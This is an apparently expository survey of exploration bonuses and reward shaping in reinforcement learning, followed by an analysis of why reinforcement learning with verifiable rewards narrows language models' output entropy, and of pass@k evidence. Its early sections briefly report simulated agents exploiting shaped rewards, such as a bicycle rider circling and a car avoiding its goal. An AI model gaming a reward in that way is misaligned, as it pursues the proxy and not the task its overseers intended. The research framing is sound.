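Suppose the start of a corridor has a potential of 0, the next junction has a potential of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving to the junction gives a reward of 0.9. Moving back gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds up to zero. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a simulated bicycle rider that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. With potential-based rewards, it would have gained nothing by circling.

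The same cancellation happens along any path. With discounting, the extra rewards for the first three steps are:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the potential of s₂. After N steps, only the two ends are left:

total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state it starts in. If the other term is zero, every policy receives the same extra amount, so the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, an agent might finish in a high-potential state instead of completing the task. According to Forbes and colleagues, Grzes solved this problem in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

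An extra reward that cancels out can still guide an inexperienced agent during training, although a fully trained agent gains nothing by pursuing it. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that this kind of shaping is equivalent to choosing better starting values for the agent's estimates.

### Taking the bonus back

Ng's potentials depend only on the state, while a novelty bonus also depends on the agent's history. Forbes and colleagues extend the proof to such bonuses with a method they call Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the game, when the program takes them all back. If the bonuses before the last step were F₀, F₁ and so on, then in a game of N steps the last step gives:

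−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

Dividing the bonuses by powers of γ makes up for the delay before the last step subtracts them. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a three-step game gives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on its first two steps. The last step subtracts 1.79, which discounts to 1.45 at the start of the game, the same as the two bonuses together.

The proof requires that a bonus never depend on what the agent does later. When that holds, the remaining bonuses and the final deduction at any point in the game add up to the negative of the bonuses already received, adjusted for discounting. Nothing the agent does now can change that total. ICM and RND meet this requirement, but most empowerment bonuses don't, because they depend partly on future actions.

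A large penalty at the end can teach the agent to avoid the end of the game, which is where the goal is. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a version that first subtracts the average bonus from each payment, so that the final deduction is zero on average. They also generalized PBIM to a method called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which can take each bonus back after a fixed delay. The table gives the average number of steps the agent needed in the key-and-door grid after training, in games of at most 640 steps. All the PBIM and GRM agents in it subtract the average bonus except where the table states otherwise:

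| Reward | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 35.9 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| PBIM without subtracting the average | 37.1 | 634.7 |
| GRM, delay of 10 steps | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 step | 36.9 | 37.5 |

With the larger β, the agent with an ordinary bonus reached the goal but took about 25 more steps than necessary, as the procrastination arithmetic suggests. The GRM agents had almost none of this delay. PBIM still took 51 steps, although the optimal policy under PBIM is the same as the task's. The theorem concerns the policy that training would eventually reach, and ten million training steps weren't enough to reach it.

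These methods work only until the agent learns that it will later lose the bonus. Forbes and colleagues say the deduction comes late so that this is hard to discover. In easier tasks, the agent may discover it before solving the task, and the bonus then stops guiding it too soon. In the easier setting, the agent took 1.67 million steps to learn with PBIM, compared with 1.46 million with the ordinary bonus and 2.95 million with no bonus.

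### Potentials that measure knowledge

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that PBIM is unsuitable for rewarding useful information, because what an agent learns in one game doesn't lose its value when the game ends. They work with Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes (BAMDPs), in which the agent's entire history is part of the state. A potential can then measure what the agent has found out as well as where it is:

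F = γΦ(history now) − Φ(history one step ago)

In one experiment, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers it had tried. With γ at 0.9, an agent that has tried 50 levers gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 51 − 50, or −4.1, for pulling a new one and −5 for pulling an old one. A new lever always gives 0.9 more than an old one on that step. Once the agent has tried all 100, every lever gives the same shaping reward of −10, so the shaping no longer favours any of them.

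In this example, the potential never decreases and has an upper limit, which are the two conditions of their theorem for ordinary reinforcement learning. The potential must therefore eventually almost stop growing. From then on, a policy that maximizes the combined reward performs the task within an arbitrarily small margin of the best possible. The agent with the lever potential tried more levers than one without it and still learned to pull the right lever every time. An agent with a bonus for varied pulls kept switching between the right lever and others.

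Lidayan and colleagues also tested Mountain Car, where a car in a valley must build up speed by first climbing the slope opposite its goal. When they rewarded the car's distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and collect more of this reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but didn't help the car learn. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping, because rolling back down didn't reduce the potential.

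Prediction error and policy entropy can go up and down, so they don't meet the conditions as they stand. For curiosity, Lidayan and colleagues suggest using the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching a noisy television can't raise that accuracy indefinitely.

They prove a broader result for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one agent over many tasks so that it learns how to adapt within each new one. In this setting, any shaping based on a potential over the history leaves the best way of learning unchanged, and no other form of extra reward can guarantee this in every case. They tested it with two slot machines, one paying out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, assigned at random. The agent had ten pulls. The potential was the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. It helped the agent learn to stop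 exploring sooner, and the agent still reached the best strategy. When they used the same number directly as a bonus, the agent too often stuck with the machine that had paid out first, even when it was the worse one.

### Letting the task set the weight

Caron and colleagues describe the usual weighted sum as a way to maximize task reward while requiring a minimum amount of exploration. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) puts the requirement on the task instead. Its method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that do as well as possible at the task. The agent can explore any amount, as long as exploring doesn't reduce its task reward.

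EIPO trains two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on the task reward plus the bonus, because nobody knows in advance how well an agent could do. If the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, EIPO gives the task reward more weight, and if it does as well or better, EIPO gives the bonus more weight. In a maze where neither policy has found the exit, both earn the same task reward and the bonus stays strong. In an easy game, the policy without the bonus soon gets ahead, so the bonus loses weight without a preset schedule. Chen and colleagues reported consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

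If the task-only policy is stuck on mediocre behaviour, a policy can meet the requirement by matching it without doing the task well. Forbes and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same, and it needs extra networks and settings.

### Keeping the bonus alive

Other researchers want the bonus to last because the agent will meet new places or has no task yet. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, train an agent to explore many environments before it receives any task. Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), rewards rarely visited states and actions that change the environment in rare ways, such as picking up a key:

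bonus = 1 / (N(state) + N(change))

This bonus vanishes everywhere after enough visits. If there is no other reward, every policy is then equally good and the agent has no reason to keep exploring. Parisi and colleagues therefore reset the counts from time to time.

Parisi and colleagues use a small example to show why resetting the visit counts at the start of each game can fail. An agent starts at A and can go to B or D. From B it can go to C and back, while D is a dead end. Each place gives a bonus of 1/n on the nth visit in the current game. Moving between B and C earns 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2 and so on, while staying at D earns 1, 1/2, 1/3. After every reset the agent goes to B again, so it never sees D. Parisi and colleagues instead reset the counts at random, with a probability of at most 1 − γ at each step. With γ at 0.99, the counts reset on average at most once every hundred steps. Some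 games then begin with high counts for B and C, which makes D the better choice.

They add that resets at the start of each game can work well when the agent also receives a task reward. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of per-game novelty. The program stores features of each screen in the current game and gives the agent a larger bonus for a screen unlike those already stored. It multiplies this bonus by a factor based on RND, which is higher for screens that have been rare throughout training. The factor can't fall below 1, so even when the agent has seen every screen in earlier games, it still earns a bonus for visiting different places within each game.

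Results from GoBI support combining the two kinds of novelty. The version that used only counts kept over all of training performed worst. The version that used only novelty within each game worked in the mazes with simple chains of rooms but had difficulty in larger ones with keys and blocked doors.

A bonus that returns in every game can also distort the task permanently. Never Give Up avoids this by training a family of policies together, each with a different bonus weight β. One policy has a β of zero and learns to maximize the task reward alone, using experience that the more exploratory policies collected. The method averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where RND had scored nothing.

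*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) adds a bandit rule, similar to UCB1, that chooses which of these policies plays the next game. The policies also differ in their discount factors. The rule compares the task reward each policy collected in recent games, so a policy with a large β continues to play as long as it finds more reward than the others. Older games drop out of the calculation, so the choice can change during training. Agent57 was the first agent to score above the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of a widely used Atari set.

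Yuan proposes another way to sustain exploration, by rewarding the entropy of the states the agent visits. Such a reward may need to be reduced on a schedule so that the agent can focus on the task. RE3, an earlier method that also rewards state entropy, lowers its bonus exponentially during training, according to Fu and colleagues.

### Losing track of the frontier

A fading bonus can also leave exploration unfinished. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this problem detachment in *Go-Explore* (2019). In their example, an agent starts between two long, unexplored areas. It explores part of the left one and uses up the bonuses there, then happens to turn right and follows fresh bonuses to the end. When it comes back, the area beyond where it stopped on the left is still new, but the path there no longer gives a bonus, and the network may have forgotten the way.

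A second problem, called derailment, occurs when the agent does try to return, but the random actions that help it explore make it lose its way. If one move in ten is random, the maze agent has a 46 per cent chance of getting through ten junctions without a mistake, but only a 2 per cent chance of getting through 50.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and how it got there. It picks a promising place, returns the agent there without exploring on the way, and then explores from that point. The frontier stays in the archive even when no bonus leads to it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged more than 43,000 points without game-specific knowledge. Its search relied on restoring saved game states, which is impossible in many real tasks.

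Jordan and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea in their four rooms by starting the agent more often in states it had rarely visited. This agent spent more time in the farthest room than the agent with only a bonus, for every β they used.

### What stays in the policy

Further training on the task alone after the bonus is gone weakens habits that reduce task reward. The key-and-door results suggest that little exploration may remain when a bonus no longer favours detours. With the larger β, the GRM agents still followed the route to the goal but had lost most of their wandering. They took about 38 steps, close to the 35.9 steps of an agent that had learned the task in the easier setting without a bonus.

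Exploration can teach an agent about places off the route it normally takes. Jordan and colleagues measured how well their agents would do from every position in the four rooms, not just the usual start. Agents that had explored with bonuses or varied starting points did well from more positions, and varied starting points gave the clearest improvement. None came close to the best possible policy everywhere.

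C-BET keeps an exploratory habit on purpose. When the agent receives a task, the program stops training its exploration policy but adds that policy's score for each action to the scores of a new task policy:

action probabilities = softmax(task scores + exploration scores)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Suppose the exploration score for picking up a key is 2 points higher than the one for walking away, and the task scores are still equal. The agent picks up the key 88 per cent of the time, although it no longer receives a bonus for doing so. If training on the task then raises the task score for walking away to 5 points above the one for picking up the key, the probability of picking up the key drops to about 5 per cent, because the task scores now outweigh the unchanged exploration scores.

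## Why reinforcement learning narrows a language model's outputs

The exploration scores in C-BET stay in the policy after the bonus is gone. Language models usually train on the task reward alone, so they have nothing comparable and explore only because they choose their words partly at random. Training makes those choices less random, often very quickly. Some narrowing is desirable, because an improving model should give fewer wrong answers. But training can also make a model stop producing correct answers that were less likely to begin with, and some of the narrowing comes from details of the algorithm unrelated to which answers are correct.

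### Learning from groups of answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one token at random from the softmax probabilities. The model is therefore a policy over tokens, and researchers usually average its policy entropy over every position in its answers.

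At most positions in a text, a language model gives one token most of the probability. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on school maths problems. The share of positions where one token had a probability of at least 90 per cent rose from 78 per cent before training to 92 per cent after 360 training steps.

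Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
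3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of the tokens in answers with a negative one.

If six of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.75. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75, before any division by the group's standard deviation. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO therefore needs answers that differ in quality, and it relies on random sampling from the model to produce them.

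### One update to three answers

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, A, B and C, and treat each whole answer as a single action. A and B are both correct. The average reward under the model's current probabilities is 0.9. With a plain policy gradient, the expected change in each logit is the answer's probability times its advantage times the step size η:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit |
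|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06η |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03η |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.09η |

A and B are equally good, but A's logit rises twice as much because the model gives A twice as often. With η equal to 1, the probabilities become about 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088, so B has become slightly less likely even though it is correct.

The effect on entropy follows from how the softmax function works. A small change Δz in the logits changes the probability of answer a by:

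Δp(a) ≈ p(a) × [Δz(a) − mean Δz]

The mean weights each answer by its probability, and here it is 0.036η. B's logit rose by less than that, so its probability fell.

With the natural logarithm, entropy is −Σ p(a) ln p(a) and its unit is the nat. To a first approximation, changing the probabilities changes the entropy by −Σ Δp(a) ln p(a), because the other term, −Σ Δp(a), is zero when the probabilities still add up to 1. Substituting the formula for Δp(a) gives:

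ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a) × [Δz(a) − mean Δz] × ln p(a)

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more likely answers tend to get larger logit increases. In the example it is about 0.024η, so entropy falls by about 0.024η nats from its starting value of 0.90.

Now suppose that only C is correct, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The advantages and the logit changes all reverse sign, and entropy rises by 0.024η nats. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lower entropy. It does so when the model's most probable answers tend to be right, as they often are for a model pretrained on a lot of text.

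Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this covariance formula in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, and credit an earlier derivation by Jiacai Liu. They measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed positive throughout and followed nearly the same curve as the loss of entropy. It was also larger on questions that were easy for the model, so training on questions a model can already answer narrows its outputs the most.

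The derivation assumes that training can adjust each logit independently. In a real network the logits share weights, so an update to one token's logit also affects others. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a more general formula in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that includes these interactions. Their main result is similar, in that entropy falls when the model already favours the tokens that earn positive advantages.

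The model could improve without changing the balance between A and B. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal update that maximizes expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. When rewards are only 0 or 1, this update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. A would remain twice as likely as B, and entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.64 nats as C disappeared. If the model never gives C and its entropy is close to zero, it has also lost one of its two correct answers.

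### How fast entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. They used several learning algorithms and did nothing to keep entropy up or to hold the model close to its starting point. Entropy fell steeply at first and then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73 per cent of the total fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, along with 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy. By update 800 these figures were 94 and 93 per cent, so the remaining two-thirds of training changed both very little.

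Verma (2026) describes one such run in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on one or a few graphics processors. The model was an agent that answered questions by searching for information over several turns. In its first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. This is equivalent to a fall from about 1.21 equally likely options per token to 1.07, calculated by taking the natural exponential of each entropy.

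Verma attributes the fall to a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of whatever worked, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and reinforces a narrower set of behaviors. In this run, the agent's attempts at each question became alike and earned similar rewards, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. The program kept running without errors, which made the problem easy to miss.

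This is one run, and Verma logged entropy only at its start and end and interpolated the curve between them. Verma also treats low entropy and vanishing advantages as the same failure measured in two ways. They often occur together, but a model that solves an easy problem in many different ways can have high entropy while every answer earns the same reward.

### A formula for the trade

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted the accuracy R and the entropy H in all of their runs:

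R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, accuracy is about 33 per cent at an entropy of 1 nat, 44 per cent at 0.5 nats and 50 per cent at zero. The first half-nat drop in entropy raises accuracy by almost 11 points, and the second by only 6.5.

The fit was close enough that the researchers could use the first 36 steps of training to predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve, and its constants changed smoothly with model size.

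Later experiments show that a model can become more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy, so the formula does not hold everywhere. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and rewarded it for entropy whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, continued to improve and ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed.

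Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven tests. Only one was strongly negative, at −0.89 on a coding test, although the model had trained only on maths. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on the five maths tests, and the correlation was 0.63 on a test of following instructions. If the model could gain accuracy only by losing entropy, all seven would be strongly negative.

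Park and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship between entropy and average accuracy when they trained a model with 15 combinations of settings. In AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps, Petrenko and colleagues found that runs tended to score higher when they kept more entropy during training. The trend was weaker on competition maths, possibly because Qwen3's developers had already optimized the models heavily for such problems.

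Cui and colleagues warned that the formula might not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and data. They also found no clear link between entropy and performance when they deliberately raised entropy. The formula may still describe training well when nobody controls entropy. But changing how the model trains can take it past the formula's ceiling, so that ceiling doesn't limit what the model can learn. Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models solving maths problems, so it is less informative about other models and tasks.

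### What clipping does to unlikely tokens

Generating answers is slow, so PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. To keep it from moving too far, the algorithm tracks a ratio for each token:

r = current probability / probability when the model wrote the answer

The algorithm then maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the tokens, where A is the advantage:

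min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit. Both ε values are often 0.2. With these values, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20 per cent if the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20 per cent if the advantage is negative.

A 20 per cent limit on how far a token's probability can change in one batch affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11 per cent before it reaches 1, so the upper limit never stops it. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops at 0.012, however good the answer it appeared in. The upper limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens while likely ones keep growing, which lowers entropy. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it stops the unlikely token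 from falling below 0.008, while the likely one can fall to 0.72.

Park and colleagues prove these two effects for a simplified model in which one token is much more likely than the rest. They also trained models on random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from that of the task. Random rewards favour no answer over another, so to a first approximation they don't change entropy on average. Any steady trend should therefore come from clipping. Entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families when both clipping limits were 0.2, and rose when the upper limit was removed. It hardly changed in a network with random starting weights, where all tokens are about equally likely.

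Earlier researchers were puzzled that random rewards improved the maths scores of Qwen models but did little for Llama or Olmo. Park and colleagues suggest that a fall in entropy caused the improvement. Since entropy fell in all three families, lower entropy alone can't be enough to improve a model's maths scores. It may help only when the model's most likely answers are already good.

With real rewards, removing the upper limit left the model with more entropy, but entropy still fell during training, so clipping is only part of the cause. Entropy also fell in the run where Cui and colleagues measured the covariance, which used no clipping.

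Jin and colleagues tested several combinations of limits, with results that match this account:

| ε_low | ε_high | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Collapsed |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | Rose |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | Collapsed most severely |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | Fell less than with both at 0.2 |
| No clipping | No clipping | Fell, but stayed higher than in the other runs that fell |

DAPO, a popular modification of GRPO, raises only the upper clipping limit, to 0.28, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more.

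### Reused answers and rounding errors

Making more updates from each batch strengthens the existing trend in entropy. When Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates, more updates made entropy fall faster with both limits at 0.2 and rise faster with the upper limit at 0.28. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy fell by nearly 90 per cent under GRPO, which reused its answers, and by considerably less under RLOO, an algorithm that made a single update from each batch. RLOO also achieved their best results in AppWorld, so GRPO's greater loss of entropy did not lead to a higher score.

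The training data also affects how much a model narrows. When Jin and colleagues trained models on fewer problems, entropy ended lower, and it was usually lower still when the problems were similar. They trace the entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which suggests that rewarding successes narrows a model more than penalizing failures does.

Petrenko and colleagues identified rounding error as a less obvious cause. Many training programs save memory by rounding the logarithm of each probability to bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. They then subtract one rounded logarithm from another and take the exponential to get the ratio r. The rounding errors are about as likely to be positive as negative, but the exponential enlarges the positive ones more, so the calculated ratio is slightly too high on average.

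As a result, tokens with a rising probability reach the upper limit too early, and tokens with a falling probability reach the lower limit too late. This has the same effect as making ε_high smaller and ε_low larger, the combination with the most severe collapse in the table. When Petrenko and colleagues removed this rounding and trained with a more precise 16-bit format, the entropy of a model trained with DAPO in AppWorld rose instead of collapsing. They warn that some collapses reported in earlier papers may have been due to numerical precision. The size of the effect in other settings is uncertain, because their test changed two things at once and used one model on one task.

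### Drift from sampling

Huang and colleagues describe a cause of narrowing that would remain even if the rewards favoured no answer and training used no clipping. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers, each half the time. In a small batch, one will often come up more than the other by chance. If training copies the batch, the model might move to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.4 and 0.6. Averaged over these two outcomes, each answer still has a probability of 0.5, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both. The next batch comes from the altered model, so the errors accumulate.

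Later batches can undo some of the drift, and entropy can rise on any single step, but on average it falls. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.325 nats. An update that is equally likely to move the first probability to 0.95 or 0.85 changes the entropy to either 0.199 or 0.423, which average 0.311. Huang and colleagues prove that entropy falls on average whenever the updates average out to zero and entropy, plotted along each possible update, curves downwards.

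They illustrate this with a model that gets a reward of −1 for every answer. Training penalizes the likelier answers more often because the model gives them more often, and this tends to raise entropy on a typical step. The theorem still predicts that entropy falls on average, so it must occasionally drop by a large amount in a single step. Their experiment showed such drops.

In GRPO, a group in which every answer earns the same reward produces no update and therefore no drift. But when a group contains both right and wrong answers, chance still determines which right answers appear most often. The theorem gives the direction of the drift but not its speed, and the effect may be small over a typical training run. In the experiments with random rewards, entropy rose once Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, so the lower limit must have added more entropy than the drift removed.

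## What language models lose when entropy falls

Entropy can fall when a model stops making mistakes or when it stops finding some of its correct solutions. To investigate which has happened, researchers usually give the model many attempts at the same problem and check whether any of them succeeds.

### Many attempts at one problem

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a narrow model is right 90 per cent of the time on half the problems in a test and never on the rest, while a broad model is right 20 per cent of the time on every problem. Their average scores are:

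| Attempts (k) | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 49.95% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 49.995% | 59.0% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 97.2% |

The narrow model is better for someone who asks only once, but the broad model is the better candidate for further training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a GRPO group of eight answers includes a correct one less than 1 per cent of the time.

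To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer among four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 per cent. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that the formula does not measure how varied the correct answers are. A model that repeats one solution gets the same score as a model with twenty different solutions if both are right equally often.

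*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that the score at large k can also include lucky guesses. Every answer in AIME, a maths competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 6 per cent of the problems with 64 attempts each and 64 per cent with 1,024. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends values of k between 2 and 32. But a small k will usually miss rare solutions. A solution that the model finds once in a thousand tries has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing in 32.

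### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a Qwen model specialized in maths, and Llama 3.1 8B. The six maths tests ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. The researchers also tested models on coding and on maths problems with images.

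The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

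Success rates on individual problems show how both can happen. Training pushed many success rates close to 100 per cent, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more frequent without giving it new ways to reason.

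To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such school word problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Coding showed the same overall pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the result.

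Lower entropy only partly explains why the trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This may be because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, including mistakes, but doesn't restore the base model's ranking of them.

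The claim that training adds no new reasoning has weaker support. Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two AIME problems with 16 answers each. They also found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model at every k, so some kinds of training can extend a model beyond its base model's range.

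### Checking the reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter score called CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An answer counts only if it is correct and another language model approves the reasoning. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of answers that meet both conditions.

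The score is only as good as the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and introduced errors. The table gives the percentage that each judge accepted:

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | The score's original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
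| Wrong final answer only | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

None of the judges reliably noticed a wrong number in the middle of a solution. The first two rejected most solutions whose final answer contradicted the reasoning, but accepted more when the same error appeared throughout. Their decisions depended mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

At k = 64, requiring the judge's approval lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models by 19.7 points on average, but lowered newer models' scores by only 4.1. CoT-Pass@K therefore adds little to ordinary pass@k for the newer models, and it can't establish whether training has improved their reasoning.

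Taşaltı and colleagues also show how much pass@k depends on the length limit. When they let two newer models write longer answers to AIME 2026, pass@64 rose from 40.0 to 96.7 per cent, because the old limit had cut off most answers. A comparison at a fixed limit can therefore penalize the model that writes longer answers.

### Longer training and new strategies

A language model gives almost every possible text a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. The practical question is whether training can make a solution common when the base model almost never writes it.

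*ProRL*, which NVIDIA researchers published in May 2025, argued that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve problems its base model cannot, if training lasts long enough. Their model beat its base model on many pass@k tests, including tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. On some maths tests, though, the trained model's advantage disappeared or reversed at large k.

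NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep entropy up, the researchers raised the upper clipping limit to 0.4, used a high sampling temperature and penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled or performance dropped, they replaced that copy with a more recent version. NVIDIA reports that pass@1 rose by 14.7 per cent in maths and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. These gains alone aren't enough to rebut Yue and colleagues, because pass@1 can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks.

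The two groups also got different results from the penalty. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty ten times as strong as NVIDIA's barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. NVIDIA's weaker penalty and its resets may explain the difference, since they let the model move further from where it started.

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one simple step at a time, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The model learned to solve new problems that, before this training, it had rarely solved even with far more attempts.

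The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the model trained with GRPO produced valid short solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. In the artificial task, new strategies emerged only after some kinds of pretraining. The starting model needed weak versions of the right procedures, which reinforcement learning then combined into reliable strategies. These findings are compatible with Yue and colleagues' results, but they contradict a general rule that reinforcement learning can only repeat what a base model already does.

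Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found gains and losses in the same model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on very hard maths problems. Pass@32 rose from 16 to 23 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's puzzle solutions, and to 29 per cent after reinforcement learning.

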